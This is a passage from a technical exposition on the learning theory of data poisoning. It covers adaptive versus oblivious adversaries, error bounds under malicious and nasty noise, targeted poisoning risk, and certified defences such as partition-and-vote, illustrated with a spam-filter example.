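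Blanc and Valiant prove that, for every adaptive attack, some random mixture of oblivious attacks imitates it to within ε after subsampling. The mixture's success rate is the average of the success rates of its parts, so at least one oblivious attack in it succeeds at least as often as the mixture does. Seeing the sample therefore raises the adversary's success rate by at most ε.

To find the mixture, the proof reveals k randomly chosen examples from the corrupted set and treats each possible outcome as a separate case. (For the labels that all agree, one revealed label is enough.) Two errors then have to be small on average over the cases:

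- The n examples may still depend on one another. Their distance from independence is at most √(n² ln d / 2k) + 2nk/m. For large m, revealing more examples reduces it.
- A single example may follow a distribution that the oblivious adversary could not have chosen. Over n examples, this error is at most about n√(k ln d / 2m) when m is much larger than k. Revealing more examples increases it, because each case becomes more unusual.

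Controlling the first error requires k of order n² ln d / ε². The second error is then of order n² ln d / (ε√m), which falls to ε when m reaches the order of n⁴ (ln d)² / ε⁴.

This is a very large number. The table uses 1 for the constant in the bound, although the two error estimates give about 4 at best.

| Examples used by A | What the adversary may change | d | m for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
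| 100 | Labels, two classes | 2 | 4.8 × 10¹¹ |
| 100 | Links and labels in the spam example | 4 | 1.9 × 10¹² |
| 100 | A whole CIFAR-10 image and its label | about 10⁷³⁹⁹ | 2.9 × 10²⁰ |
| 1,000 | Labels, two classes | 2 | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ |

A filter that learns from 100 messages would need a pool of 480 billion to pick them from. Doubling n or halving ε multiplies the required pool size by 16. The number of possible corruptions matters much less, because the pool size depends only on its logarithm.

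The theorem shows that if a task is possible against the oblivious adversary and d is finite, an adaptive adversary can't make it impossible. The theorem guarantees nothing for a dataset of ordinary size. Blanc and Valiant suggest that practitioners who are unsure which adversary they face should try subsampling anyway. That may be reasonable, but practitioners lose the accuracy that the discarded data would have provided.

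The theorem also covers malicious noise, which is at least as powerful as Huber contamination and no more powerful than an adaptive adversary that only adds data. Since those two are equivalent up to polynomial factors in the sample size, malicious noise is equivalent to both in the same sense.

### Tasks in which seeing the sample helps

Seeing the sample gives an adaptive adversary little advantage against a filter that counts labels, because anyone who knows the data distribution P can predict the counts in a large sample. It helps more against a learner that relies on relations between examples, such as repeats.

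Suppose a spam campaign uses k sender addresses equally often, and an investigator wants to estimate k. Two messages share an address with probability 1/k. A sample of 1,000 messages therefore contains about 50 matching pairs if k is 10,000, but only about 0.5 if k is a million. An oblivious adversary that discards half of the distribution can't hide this difference, because it can only concentrate the mail on fewer addresses, which at most doubles the expected number of matches.

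An adaptive adversary can hide whether k is 10,000 or a million. Suppose it sees 2,000 messages and may delete 1,000. If k is 10,000, about 360 of the messages share an address with another one. The adversary deletes all of these and about 640 others, so the investigator receives 1,000 messages from 1,000 different addresses. The adversary can produce the same result if k is a million.

Blanc and Valiant prove that this attack greatly increases the sample size the investigator needs. If k can be anything up to M, the investigator needs a sample of order √M against the oblivious adversary and of order M against the adaptive one, up to logarithmic factors. For M = 1,000,000, that means about a thousand messages against the oblivious adversary and about a million against the adaptive one.

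The result is consistent with the equivalence theorem, which allows a sample of order n⁴, while this task requires only about n². It also illustrates why requesting a large sample weakens the attack. Among a million messages from 10,000 addresses, each address appears about 100 times. The adversary can delete half of the messages, but the other 500,000 still come from at most 10,000 addresses, so a random 1,000 of them will again contain about 50 matching pairs or more.

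Canonne and colleagues found a gap in a more standard problem, Gaussian mean testing. The data are points in D dimensions with independent, normally distributed coordinates of variance 1. A tester has to decide whether the mean is zero or at least a distance α from zero. On clean data, it can check whether the average of the points is unusually long, which takes about √D/α² points. With a share η of corrupted points, the required sample sizes are, up to logarithmic factors:

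- adaptive adversary: the larger of √D/α² and Dη²/α⁴;
- oblivious adversary: the largest of √D/α², Dη³/α⁴ and m₀, where m₀ is the smaller of D^(2/3)η^(2/3)/α^(8/3) and Dη/α².

For D = 1,000,000, α = 0.1 and η = 0.01, these formulas give about 100,000 points for clean data, 215,000 against the oblivious adversary and 1,000,000 against the adaptive one, if constants and logarithms are ignored.

The gap comes from the direction of the corrupted points. The sum of the clean points is never exactly zero, and its direction is random. An oblivious adversary has to guess this direction, and in D dimensions the correlation between its guess and the true direction is typically about 1/√D, or 0.001 in the example. As Canonne and colleagues explain, an adversary that sees the sample can raise the correlation to 1. Its points then reinforce the random error in the clean data and make a mean of zero look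 nonzero.

Canonne and colleagues show that the lower bound for adaptive adversaries holds even if they can only add points, so the gap comes from seeing the sample rather than from deleting points. Blanc and Valiant note that, for suitable parameters, a task that requires n points against the oblivious adversary requires at least about n^(4/3) against the adaptive one. This increase is again well within what their theorem allows.

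The gap may also matter little in practice, because the tester that achieves the smaller sample size against oblivious adversaries is not computationally efficient. Canonne and colleagues prove that a large class of efficient tests, those based on low-degree polynomials, need as many points against a Huber adversary as against an adaptive one. In the related problem of estimating the mean rather than testing it, the two adversaries are equally powerful even when the estimator has unlimited computing time.

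Lechner and colleagues construct a task in which the gap is infinite. The learner has to estimate an unknown distribution from a known class. Each distribution in the class produces three kinds of item. Most items are identical and carry no information. A small share are members of a finite set B, all equally likely. An even smaller share are markers that identify B. On clean data, the learner waits for a marker, from which it can determine the whole distribution.

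An adaptive adversary that can only add items waits until the sample is complete. If the true set is B, the adversary picks a much smaller set B′ that contains every member in the sample, and adds markers naming B′. If the true set is B′, it adds markers naming B instead. Both sets are so large that repeats are unlikely. Either way, the learner sees markers for two sets that each contain all the members in the sample, and it can't tell which markers are genuine. More data do not help, because the class contains larger sets for every sample size. No learner can keep its error within any fixed multiple of η.

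An oblivious adversary has to choose B′ before the sample is drawn. The sample will then contain members of B that lie outside B′, which reveal that the marker is false. Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2023, as Lechner and colleagues recall, that any class of distributions learnable from clean data remains learnable under oblivious additive contamination.

This example is consistent with the equivalence theorem. Its domain is infinite, so an adversary that can add any item has infinitely many choices, d is infinite, and the theorem gives no finite bound on m. Lechner and colleagues conclude that any version of the reduction for learning distributions must depend in some way on the size of the domain. For an adversary that only deletes items, d is 2 even on an infinite domain, so the theorem applies. Since adaptive deletion also makes their class unlearnable, oblivious deletion must too.

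### When choosing the examples matters

The equivalence theorem compares adversaries that can make the same kinds of change. It relates malicious noise to Huber contamination, and nasty noise to total variation contamination. It does not relate malicious noise to nasty noise, because only the nasty adversary can choose which clean examples to remove. Blanc and colleagues ask how much this extra power helps the adversary.

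They assume that some function in a known class labels all clean data correctly. If computing time is unlimited, the extra power helps the adversary little. The learner can search the whole class for the function that agrees with the most training examples, and under both kinds of noise its error is at most a constant times η. This search is usually far too slow, so the question is how well an efficient learner can do, one whose running time grows only polynomially with problem size.

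The answer depends on whether the learner must cope with every distribution of inputs. Suppose an efficient learner does, and it achieves error ε under malicious noise at rate η. Blanc and colleagues prove that an efficient learner then also exists for nasty noise at the same rate, with error at most

1.01 (ε(1 − η) + η).

For η = 0.05 and ε = 0.06, this is 0.108, close to the 2η that no deterministic learner can avoid under nasty noise.

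The proof uses subsampling to replace the nasty adversary with an oblivious one that removes a share η of the clean distribution and adds the same amount of new data. The remainder is another clean distribution with the same labelling function. The learner can handle every distribution, including this one, and the added data are no worse than malicious noise, so its classifier is wrong on at most a share ε of the remaining mass. The classifier may also be wrong on all of the removed mass, so its total error is at most ε(1 − η) + η.

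This argument fails if the learner works only for one fixed distribution, such as uniformly random inputs, because the removal changes the distribution. The gap between the two kinds of noise can then be arbitrarily large if one-way functions exist. (A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography assumes that they exist.) For any factor r, say 1,000, Blanc and colleagues construct a class of functions and a noise rate η such that an efficient learner reaches high accuracy under malicious noise at rate η, but no efficient learner reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r.

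Their construction hides a secret key in the labels. On one part of the inputs, the labels encode a codeword, with each bit repeated many times. On the rest, the labels look random to anyone without the key. The learner can compute the key from the codeword and a short extra string, so learning the function requires recovering the codeword.

A malicious adversary can only add examples with the same inputs and the opposite label, not remove the labels that encode a bit. The learner can tell from the contradiction that the bit was tampered with, but not what it was. The code is designed to tolerate many such erasures, so the learner can narrow the codeword down to a short list and use the remaining labels to find the right one.

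Every codeword consists almost entirely of zeros, so a nasty adversary needs only a small budget to change the few ones to zeros. This leaves no contradictions and makes every codeword look the same, so the learner cannot find the key.

A learner that had to handle every distribution would fail on this class even without noise, because the distribution might never produce an input from the part that spells out the codeword. The construction therefore does not contradict the equivalence for such learners. Blanc and colleagues call the class artificial, and whether any natural learning problem has a similar gap is an open question.

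The successful learner in this construction treats contradictions as evidence of tampering. Many learners instead let contradictory examples cancel out. Blanc and colleagues call an algorithm ICE, for "ignore contradictory examples", if adding the same input twice, once with each label, never changes its output. The spam filter is an ICE algorithm, because adding one spam label and one legitimate label to the same group leaves the majority unchanged.

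For ICE algorithms, the gap is at most a factor of two, even for a fixed distribution. If an efficient ICE algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate η, then for any fixed c < 1/2 some efficient learner tolerates nasty noise at rate cη with almost the same error. This holds because a malicious adversary can imitate a nasty one by using twice as many corrupted examples. For each example the nasty adversary would replace, the malicious adversary adds a copy with the opposite label, which cancels the original, and then adds the new example. Blanc and colleagues also show that the factor of two is necessary in general, again if one-way functions exist.

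The spam filter's budgets fit this pattern. When the gap between the two labels is g, the budget under malicious noise is 2/(1 + g) times the budget under nasty noise. This ratio is 1.43 for the attack on "link" and approaches 2 as g approaches 0.

### Keeping the dataset secret

An attacker who can't see the training data has to act obliviously, so these results also show how much it helps to keep the data secret. Blanc and Valiant conclude that private data are not much more robust than public data, while Canonne and colleagues describe secrecy as a potential partial defence. They differ mainly in what they count as a large difference. A polynomial factor in the sample size doesn't change which tasks are possible, but it matters a great deal to someone who has 300,000 data points and can't get more. By the formulas in the mean-testing example, that sample is larger than required if the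 data are secret but much smaller than required if they are public. However, the owner could benefit only by using a test that is too slow to run on a problem of that size.

Keeping the sample secret also gives limited protection. The oblivious adversaries in these theorems know P and the learning algorithm, and lack only the particular examples drawn. A company that hides its mail archive from a spammer gains little if the spammer can collect similar mail elsewhere.

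Subsampling relies on a different secret, the random choice of n examples from the full m. The owner can publish all m examples and let the attacker study them, as long as the choice is made after the attack and the attacker can't predict it. An attacker who can still edit the data after the choice is as well informed as one who faces no subsampling.

Hiding the data also does not limit what the attacker can change. With a large sample, the attack on "link" requires corrupting the same share of the mail whether or not the attacker has seen the sample. The required share rises if the owner instead prevents the attacker from choosing which existing messages to alter, so that it can only add new ones.

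## The error that a poisoning budget forces on any learner

For each adversary and poisoning budget η, there is a level of error that no learner can be sure of avoiding, however much data and computing time it has. This is because two different clean distributions can lead to the same corrupted one.

### Two rules that the data can't separate

Suppose a company knows that all its mail without attachments is legitimate. Mail with attachments is either all spam or all legitimate, and its spam filter has to learn which. Let δ be the share of mail with attachments. The two candidate rules differ only on mail with attachments, so the wrong rule has a clean error of δ.

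A malicious adversary turns every example it may replace into an attachment with the wrong label. A nasty adversary, which can choose its examples, relabels half of the attachments. The training data then look like this:

| Training example | Malicious noise | Nasty noise |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, legitimate | (1 − η)(1 − δ) | 1 − δ |
| Attachment, right label | (1 − η)δ | δ/2 |
| Attachment, wrong label | η | δ/2 |

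The malicious adversary makes the two labels on attachments equally common when (1 − η)δ = η, or δ = η/(1 − η). The training data then have the same distribution whether or not attachments are really spam, so a larger sample doesn't help. A learner that outputs a fixed rule must choose one label for attachments. In at least one of the two cases, it chooses the wrong label with probability ½ or more, and a wrong choice gives it an error of δ. No such learner can therefore guarantee an error below η/(1 − η) with confidence above ½.

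Kearns and Li proved this bound in 1993, and Diochnos gives a version of their proof. It applies to any class with two rules that agree on one input and disagree on another. The input they agree on matters because the adversary can only balance the labels on a small part of the data. If the only candidates were a rule and its exact opposite, they would disagree on every input, and a learner could pick the right one for any η below ½ by choosing the one that matches most of the data.

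In the table, the nasty adversary's labels are already balanced, so it only needs enough budget to relabel half of the attachments. This relabelling uses a share δ/2 of the sample, and setting that share equal to the budget η gives δ = 2η.

At η = 0.1 the unavoidable error is 0.111 under malicious noise and 0.20 under nasty noise. In both cases the learner sees the same mixture of 80% plain messages, 10% messages with attachments labelled spam and 10% messages with attachments labelled legitimate. The clean mail behind this mixture has attachments in 11.1% of messages under malicious noise and in 20% under nasty noise.

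Neither attack depends on the sample. The malicious attack is Huber contamination in which Q consists entirely of mislabelled attachments, and the nasty attack shifts the distribution by η in total variation. Oblivious adversaries can therefore force the same errors.

Under the malicious bound, a learner can guarantee an error below ε only if η, the fraction of examples the adversary controls, is below ε/(1 + ε). For example, guaranteeing an error below 1% requires that the adversary control less than 0.99% of the examples.

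### Guessing at prediction time

The filter could also toss a coin for every message with an attachment. Its error is then δ/2 whichever rule is right. At η = 0.1 this is 0.056 under malicious noise and 0.10 under nasty noise, half the worst-case error of a fixed rule.

*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) proves that learners can reach the lower value for malicious noise, ½ · η/(1 − η), on any class of rules with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension d is the largest number of inputs that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. The link filter has d = 2, because its four rules cover all four ways of labelling two kinds of message. A filter that decides separately about each of 100 senders has d = 100. The new learner gets within ε of the optimum with a sample of order d/ε². To come this close, earlier methods needed more examples than there are possible inputs. With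 a sample proportional to d, their error was 6/7 that of a fixed rule, or about 0.095 at η = 0.1.

For nasty noise, the best error with randomised predictions is 1.5η if the learner must handle every distribution of inputs, and η if it must handle only one fixed distribution. Tossing a coin therefore lowers the worst-case error in both cases. But the coin is certain to misclassify half of the attachments, when a fixed rule might have been right about all of them. It can also give the same message different answers on different days.

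### Choosing the rule that agrees with most of the data

The exhaustive search mentioned earlier, which picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples, matches the lower bounds for fixed rules. Suppose again that one rule in the class labels all clean data correctly.

Under malicious noise, the adversary corrupts at most a share η of the data, so the correct rule disagrees with at most that share. A rule with error e on clean data disagrees with at least a share (1 − η)e, because the adversary can't change the other examples. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements chooses such a rule only if (1 − η)e ≤ η, so its error is at most η/(1 − η).

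Under nasty noise, the correct rule again disagrees with at most a fraction η of the examples. The adversary can replace up to a fraction η of the examples that reveal another rule's mistakes, so a rule with error e still disagrees with at least e − η. The learner chooses that rule only if e − η ≤ η, which gives e ≤ 2η.

These calculations ignore sampling error, which vanishes as the sample grows if d is finite. The sample has to be large when the noise rate η is close to the limit ε/(1 + ε). *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, by Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues, showed that learning under malicious noise takes at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, up to logarithmic factors, where Δ is the distance between η and the limit. With η = 0.1 and a target error ε of 0.12, Δ is about 0.007, and the two terms are about 2,400 and 140d.

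Computing time is the bigger obstacle. The search is NP-hard even for the earlier rules that require every feature on some list, and 100 possible features already allow about 10³⁰ lists. The randomised learner for malicious noise has the same difficulty, since it is efficient only if it has a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest disagreements. The bounds therefore establish how much information remains after the attack, but a learner that runs in reasonable time may do much worse.

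### When the attacker knows the test point

All these bounds concern the average error over fresh messages. Their proofs assume that the test message is drawn independently of the finished classifier. In targeted poisoning, the attacker knows the test message before corrupting the data, so the classifier depends on that message, and its average error is weak evidence of whether it classifies that message correctly.

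Suppose 100 senders write equally often, each sends only spam or only legitimate mail, and the filter labels each sender by majority vote. A training set of 100,000 messages contains about 1,000 from each. An attacker with a budget of 0.6% can change 600 labels, which is enough to reverse the filter's label for one sender but not for two, so the poisoned filter's average error is about 1%. But an attacker who knows who sent the test message can change 600 of that sender's labels, and the filter then gets the test message wrong almost every time.

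Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, measure this danger by the adversarial risk. For a clean sample S and a test point (x, y) drawn independently from P, this is the probability that the attacker can replace at most ηn examples of S so that the learner misclassifies x. The attacker knows x but doesn't choose it, so the adversarial risk is the share of test points that are vulnerable, whereas an attacker who can choose the target will choose a vulnerable one.

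In the realizable case, some rule in the class makes no errors on clean data. The best achievable adversarial risk is of order ηd for any sample of at least 1/η examples. With a smaller sample, the attacker can't change even one example. Some learner keeps the risk below c₁ηd on every realizable distribution, and every learner has a risk of at least c₂ηd or 1/100, whichever is smaller, on some distribution. The constants c₁ and c₂ don't depend on the class, but c₁ is much larger than c₂.

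A variant of the sender example shows why d appears. Take d senders whose labels can be anything, let d − 1 of them each send slightly less than a share 2η of the mail, and let the last one send the rest. If the test message comes from a rare sender, the attacker relabels half of that sender's training messages, which make up at most about a share η of the training data. The filter then has equal numbers of both labels for that sender and can do no better than chance. The other senders' labels don't help, since they are unrelated. The rare senders together send nearly 2η(d − 1) of the mail, and the filter errs on half of it, so the risk is about η(d − 1). An attacker who didn't know which sender the test message would come from would have to divide its budget among the rare senders.

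The matching upper bound comes from a learner that splits the data and votes:

1. Divide the sample into about 7ηn parts, each with at least 1/(7η) examples.
2. Train a separate classifier on each part.
3. Classify a new message by majority vote.

With 10,000 examples and a budget of η = 0.1%, the attacker can change 10 examples, and the learner has 70 classifiers trained on about 140 examples each. The changes can corrupt at most 10 classifiers. The attacker needs 35 wrong votes to overturn the result for a message, so at least 25 classifiers must be wrong about it even without the changes. On realizable data, a good classifier trained on k clean examples has an average error of order d/k, which here is 7ηd. The share of messages on which at least 25 of 70 such classifiers are wrong is at most 70/25 = 2.8 times this average error, so it is still of order ηd.

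Splitting the training data into more parts reduces the share of votes the attacker can spoil, but it leaves each classifier with less data to learn from. The margin of the vote also yields a certificate for each prediction, which the next section covers.

This learner is deterministic, so an attacker gains nothing by knowing how it works. However, the majority vote of several rules need not itself be a rule in the class. For linear classifiers in k dimensions, Hanneke and colleagues give a version that outputs a single linear classifier, but their bound on its risk grows to order ηk³. They leave open whether this increase is necessary.

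### Randomness when no rule is perfect

Usually, no rule in the class fits the clean data perfectly. In this agnostic case, let OPT be the clean error of the best rule. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a deterministic learner can keep the adversarial risk below C · OPT plus a term of order ηd, for some constant C, and that C must be at least 2 for deterministic learners.

A factor of 2 does serious harm if OPT is large. If all messages come from a single sender and half are spam, no filter can have an error below 0.5. A deterministic filter trained on 10,000 of these messages predicts the more common label. The number of spam labels typically differs from 5,000 by only about 50, so an attacker who may change 100 labels can nearly always make the wrong label for the test message the more common one. The filter then errs about 98% of the time, although the attacker changes only 1% of the data.

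A filter that votes over a random subsample of 100 messages does much better. The 100 changes lower the share of spam labels from 50% to 49%, which lowers the probability of a spam majority in the subsample from 0.50 to about 0.42. If the test message is spam, the filter errs with probability 0.58, compared with 0.98 for a vote over all the messages. Its excess error, the error above OPT, is 0.08.

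Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) prove in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that the smallest excess error in the agnostic case is of order √(ηd), up to logarithmic factors, and that randomised learners can achieve it.

The lower bound starts with the case of a single sender. Let F(p) be the probability that the learner predicts spam when a share p of the sender's mail is spam. A learner that does well on clean data must usually predict legitimate at p = ½ − √η and spam at p = ½ + √η, so F rises by a constant amount over an interval of width 2√η. Within that interval, F must rise by at least a constant times √η over some stretch of width 2η. If the true share of spam lies in the middle of that stretch, the attacker can shift the share in the training data by η in the harmful direction, which changes the prediction with a probability of order √η. With d senders, the attacker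 uses its whole budget on the sender of the test message. That sender accounts for only 1/d of the data, so ηd replaces η in the bound.

Subsampling isn't stable enough for every class of rules, so the general learner draws a rule at random and favours those that fit the data. With H rules, it picks rule h with probability proportional to

exp(−t · L(h)), where t = √(ln H / η)

and L(h) is the share of training examples on which h is wrong. Changing a share η of the data changes each L(h) by at most η, so each weight changes by a factor of at most exp(tη) = exp(√(η ln H)). This is close to 1 when η ln H is small, so the attack barely affects the choice. If the class is infinite, the learner first uses a small random subsample to pick a finite list of representative rules. The subsample is small enough that it probably contains no poisoned examples.

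Randomness helps even if the attacker can see the random numbers, but simply drawing a subsample doesn't, because an attacker who knows which 100 messages the filter will draw can relabel all of them. The filter can instead compute the probability g that a random subsample would have a spam majority, draw a random number r between 0 and 1, and predict spam if r ≤ g. The attack still lowers g only from 0.50 to 0.42. Knowing r doesn't help the attacker, because the same changes are best for every r, so the error stays at 0.58. Chornomaz and colleagues prove more generally that any guarantee a learner can achieve against an attacker who can't see the random numbers is also achievable against one who can.

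The attack on deterministic filters need not work on a filter that uses a random r, even though the filter is deterministic once r is known. The attack requires mail whose share of spam lies almost exactly at the point where the filter changes its answer. That point varies with r, and the clean distribution is fixed before r is drawn.

To compare the rates, take d = 10 and η = 0.001, or one poisoned example in a thousand:

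| Setting | Rate | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, realizable, nasty noise, fixed rule | 2η | 0.002 |
| Targeted, realizable | order ηd | 0.01 |
| Targeted, agnostic, excess error | order √(ηd) | 0.1 |

The last two values leave out constants that matter a great deal. For the agnostic case, Chornomaz and colleagues give an upper bound of 36√(ηd) · ln(e/(ηd)) and a lower bound of √(ηd)/36. In the example these are about 20 and 0.003. An error can't exceed 1, so the upper bound is uninformative here. It drops below 1 only when ηd is less than about 0.000004, which for d = 10 means fewer than one poisoned example in two million. The theorem therefore describes how the error scales. Reducing the attacker's budget by a factor of 100 divides the realizable rate by 100 but the agnostic rate by only 10.

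If OPT is much smaller than √(ηd), the deterministic learner's bound of C · OPT plus order ηd is lower than the agnostic rate, because multiplying such a small OPT by C adds little error.

Training on more data doesn't remove the excess error. Chornomaz and colleagues show that for every learner there is a single distribution on which the attacker can force an excess of order √(ηd) at infinitely many sample sizes.

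### Making an unlikely failure likely

The attack on the deterministic filter changed only about √n of n labels. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2019) found that such small attacks exist for any deterministic learner if the failure the attacker wants sometimes happens without an attack.

Choose any bad property of the trained classifier, such as misclassifying one particular message or having an error above 5%. Let q be the probability that training on n clean examples produces a classifier with this property. Then for any γ, an attacker who replaces at most

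√(n ln(1/(qγ)))

examples can raise the probability of the bad property to at least 1 − γ. For a failure that normally occurs in 1% of training runs, the attacker needs this many replacements to make it occur in 99%:

| Training examples | Replacements | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 303 | 3.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 3,035 | 0.30% |
| 100,000,000 | 30,349 | 0.030% |

The number of replacements grows, but the share shrinks towards zero. All the replacements carry correct labels, so checking labels wouldn't expose the attack.

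The proof uses concentration of measure, the tendency of random objects with many independent parts to lie close to every set that isn't too improbable. Here the object is the training set, and the distance between two training sets is the number of examples in which they differ. Let B be the collection of training sets that lead to the bad property, so that B has probability q. By an inequality due to Talagrand, the probability that a random training set is more than b replacements away from B is at most

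exp(−b²/n) / q.

Setting this equal to γ and solving for b gives the budget above. The attacker looks at the clean training set, finds a member of B that differs from it by at most b replacements, and substitutes that member for the clean set.

The theorem assumes that the clean examples are independent draws and that a fixed function gives their true labels. The attacker sees the whole training set before changing it, and knows the learner and the labelling function. The learner must be deterministic, although Mahloujifar and colleagues note that the argument extends to randomised learners if the bad property concerns the distribution of their outputs.

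The most restrictive assumption is that q isn't too small. In the link example, the filter stops treating links as a sign of spam if a clean sample contains at least as many legitimate messages with links as spam messages with links. The probability of this, q, is roughly 0.8ⁿ, so ln(1/q) is about 0.22n. Talagrand's inequality then gives a budget of √(0.22n²), or about 47% of the sample whatever its size, which is more than the 20% that a direct attack on the labels needs.

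For the same reason, the result doesn't contradict the rates for targeted poisoning. If the attacker may replace on the order of √n examples, then η is of order 1/√n, and the split-and-vote learner's adversarial risk is of order d/√n, which tends to zero. On clean data, that learner must therefore be extremely unlikely to err on most individual test points, since the attacker could otherwise amplify those errors. A learner whose mistakes fall on different points in each training run is much more vulnerable, even if its average error is low.

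The theorem shows only that a suitable replacement set exists, and random changes to the training set will almost never hit B. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) gives a polynomial-time attack that finds such a set when q is a constant such as 1/1000, so a defender cannot rely on the search being infeasible in that case. The attack replaces about √n examples with other correctly labelled ones and treats the learner as a black box. It also handles the examples in order of arrival, so the attacker no longer has to see the whole training set in advance.

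*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) extended this to much smaller q. Its algorithm needs the same budget as the existence proof, up to a constant factor, and runs in time polynomial in n, 1/q and 1/γ. For each example, the algorithm estimates how much a substitute would multiply the probability of the bad property, given the examples already settled, and uses that estimate to decide whether to substitute. The attacker needs a source of fresh, correctly labelled examples and a way to test whether a given training set produces the bad property.

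In general, that test requires training the model. Estimating a probability near 1% takes roughly a thousand training runs, so even one estimate per example in a dataset of 10,000 would take ten million runs. An attacker could do that many runs against a filter that counts labels, but not against a large neural network, unless it found a way to predict the outcome of training with less computation.

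## Edits to a finite dataset and certificates against them

Most security papers describe poisoning in terms of datasets, without mentioning a distribution. They start from the dataset D of n examples that the learner would have received without interference, and define the set T(D) of datasets that an attacker could put in its place. T(D) usually contains every dataset within k edits of D.

### The reachable datasets

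Definitions of an edit vary. The last column of this table gives the smallest k that lets an attacker stop "link" from predicting "spam" in the earlier set of 100 messages.

| Permitted edits | Datasets in T(D) | Smallest k |
|---|---|---|
| Insertions and deletions | At most k examples occur in only one of the two datasets | 41 |
| Arbitrary replacements | Same size, at most k examples differ | 21 |
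| Label changes | Same inputs, at most k labels differ | 21 |
| Bounded input changes | Same labels, at most k inputs differ, each by a distance of at most r | 41, if r is large enough to add or remove a link |

The empirical distribution gives each of the n examples a weight of 1/n, so replacing k of them moves it by at most k/n in total variation distance. The count k therefore corresponds to a share η = k/n in the earlier models, and arbitrary replacement gives the attacker the same options as nasty noise with a fixed number of replacements. Theorems about nasty noise, however, assume that the clean examples are independent draws from P, and they bound an average error over fresh draws. A guarantee over T(D) concerns one actual dataset and needs no assumption about P. The examples may be duplicates, come from several sources or depend on one another.

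### An optimisation problem inside another

The attacker's task has two levels:

maximise J(θ̃) over all D̃ in T(D), where θ̃ minimises the training loss on D̃.

The attacker chooses the data at the outer level to maximise J, a measure of the attack's success, such as the number of errors on a test set. The learner fits its parameters θ̃ to those data at the inner level. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) uses this form for indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks, which differ in the outer objective.

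For a filter that counts labels, the inner problem is trivial and the best attack is obvious. For a neural network, an attacker would have to retrain the model on every candidate dataset, and there are about 2 × 10²¹ ways to choose 21 labels out of 100, so attackers look for approximate solutions. Back-gradient descent, for example, improves the poisoned examples without solving the inner problem explicitly.

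An attack found this way gives a lower bound on the possible damage, but a failed search does not rule out a better attack. A certificate is a proof that no dataset in T(D) causes more than a stated amount of damage or, most often, that none changes a given prediction. Because it covers every dataset in T(D), it holds even if the attacker knows everything about the learner.

### Clean-label limits

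A clean-label limit removes from T(D) every dataset in which an altered example carries a wrong label. The usual version keeps all labels fixed and allows only small changes to inputs. *Witches' Brew* (2020) illustrates it with a security system that classifies images of luggage. The attacker wants one particular bag classified as safe. They can alter a small part of the training set, usually less than 1%, and can change each colour value by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. People check the whole training set, but the altered images pass inspection and receive their correct labels. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) writes this limit as a set of permitted changes δ, in which δᵢ is zero for every untouched image i and no entry of δ is larger than the bound.

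The distance limit stands in for a human judgement about whether the label still fits, but it excludes many edits that would pass that judgement. Swapping one photograph of a dog for another keeps the label correct but changes most pixels by much more than the limit of 16. The attacks of Mahloujifar and colleagues use only correctly labelled replacements, so a certificate against small input changes does not cover them.

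### Voting over disjoint parts

The split-and-vote learner described earlier also provides a certificate for each prediction. Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced this certificate for deep networks in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, and knew of no earlier one against general poisoning.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote on a message, 35 for "spam" and 15 for "legitimate". Inserting or deleting one training example changes one part, and therefore at most one model. At worst, that model switches from "spam" to "legitimate", which reduces the lead by 2. After 9 edits, "spam" still leads by at least 26 to 24. A tenth edit can produce a tie. The prediction is therefore safe against 10 edits if ties go to "spam" and against 9 if they go to "legitimate". In general, the number of edits tolerated is

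⌊(N₁ − N₂ − t)/2⌋,

where N₁ and N₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With more than two classes, N₂ + t is the largest value for any rival.

A replacement may count as two edits because it deletes one example and inserts another, possibly in a different part, and so can change two votes. The same 35 to 15 result is then safe against only 4 or 5 replacements.

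This argument fails if an edit also disturbs the other parts. If the owner assigned examples by their position in a file, one insertion at the top would shift all later examples into different parts. Levine and Feizi instead assign each image using only its own content, by adding up its pixel values and taking the remainder after division by the number of parts. They also sort the examples within each part and fix the random seed, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model.

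They built a second version for attackers who can only change labels. It sorts the images without using their labels and deals them out among the parts in that order, so a changed label affects only one part. The 35 to 15 vote is then safe against 9 or 10 label changes. The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images.

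| Data and permitted edits | Parts | Accuracy without an attack | Edits tolerated for half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, insertions and deletions | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST, insertions and deletions | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, insertions and deletions | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, insertions and deletions | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, label changes | 1,000 | 89.02% | 392 |

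The certificate can never exceed half the number of parts, so a large certificate requires many small parts. On CIFAR-10, 250 parts mean about 200 images per model, and both the accuracy and the certificate are lower than with 50 parts. The label-only version does much better because all its models share features learned from the full set of unlabelled images. Sharing features is safe only if the attacker can't alter those images.

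### What one certificate covers

A certified prediction is stable but may still be wrong. Levine and Feizi therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs whose predictions are both correct and certified.

The owner usually has only the received dataset, which may already contain poison. A certificate computed from it is still useful, because undoing an attacker's insertions and deletions takes the same number of deletions and insertions. If the certificate covers 9 edits and the received dataset is within 9 edits of the clean one, a learner trained on the clean data would have given the same answer. If the attacker can only insert examples, the owner needs a certificate against deletions.

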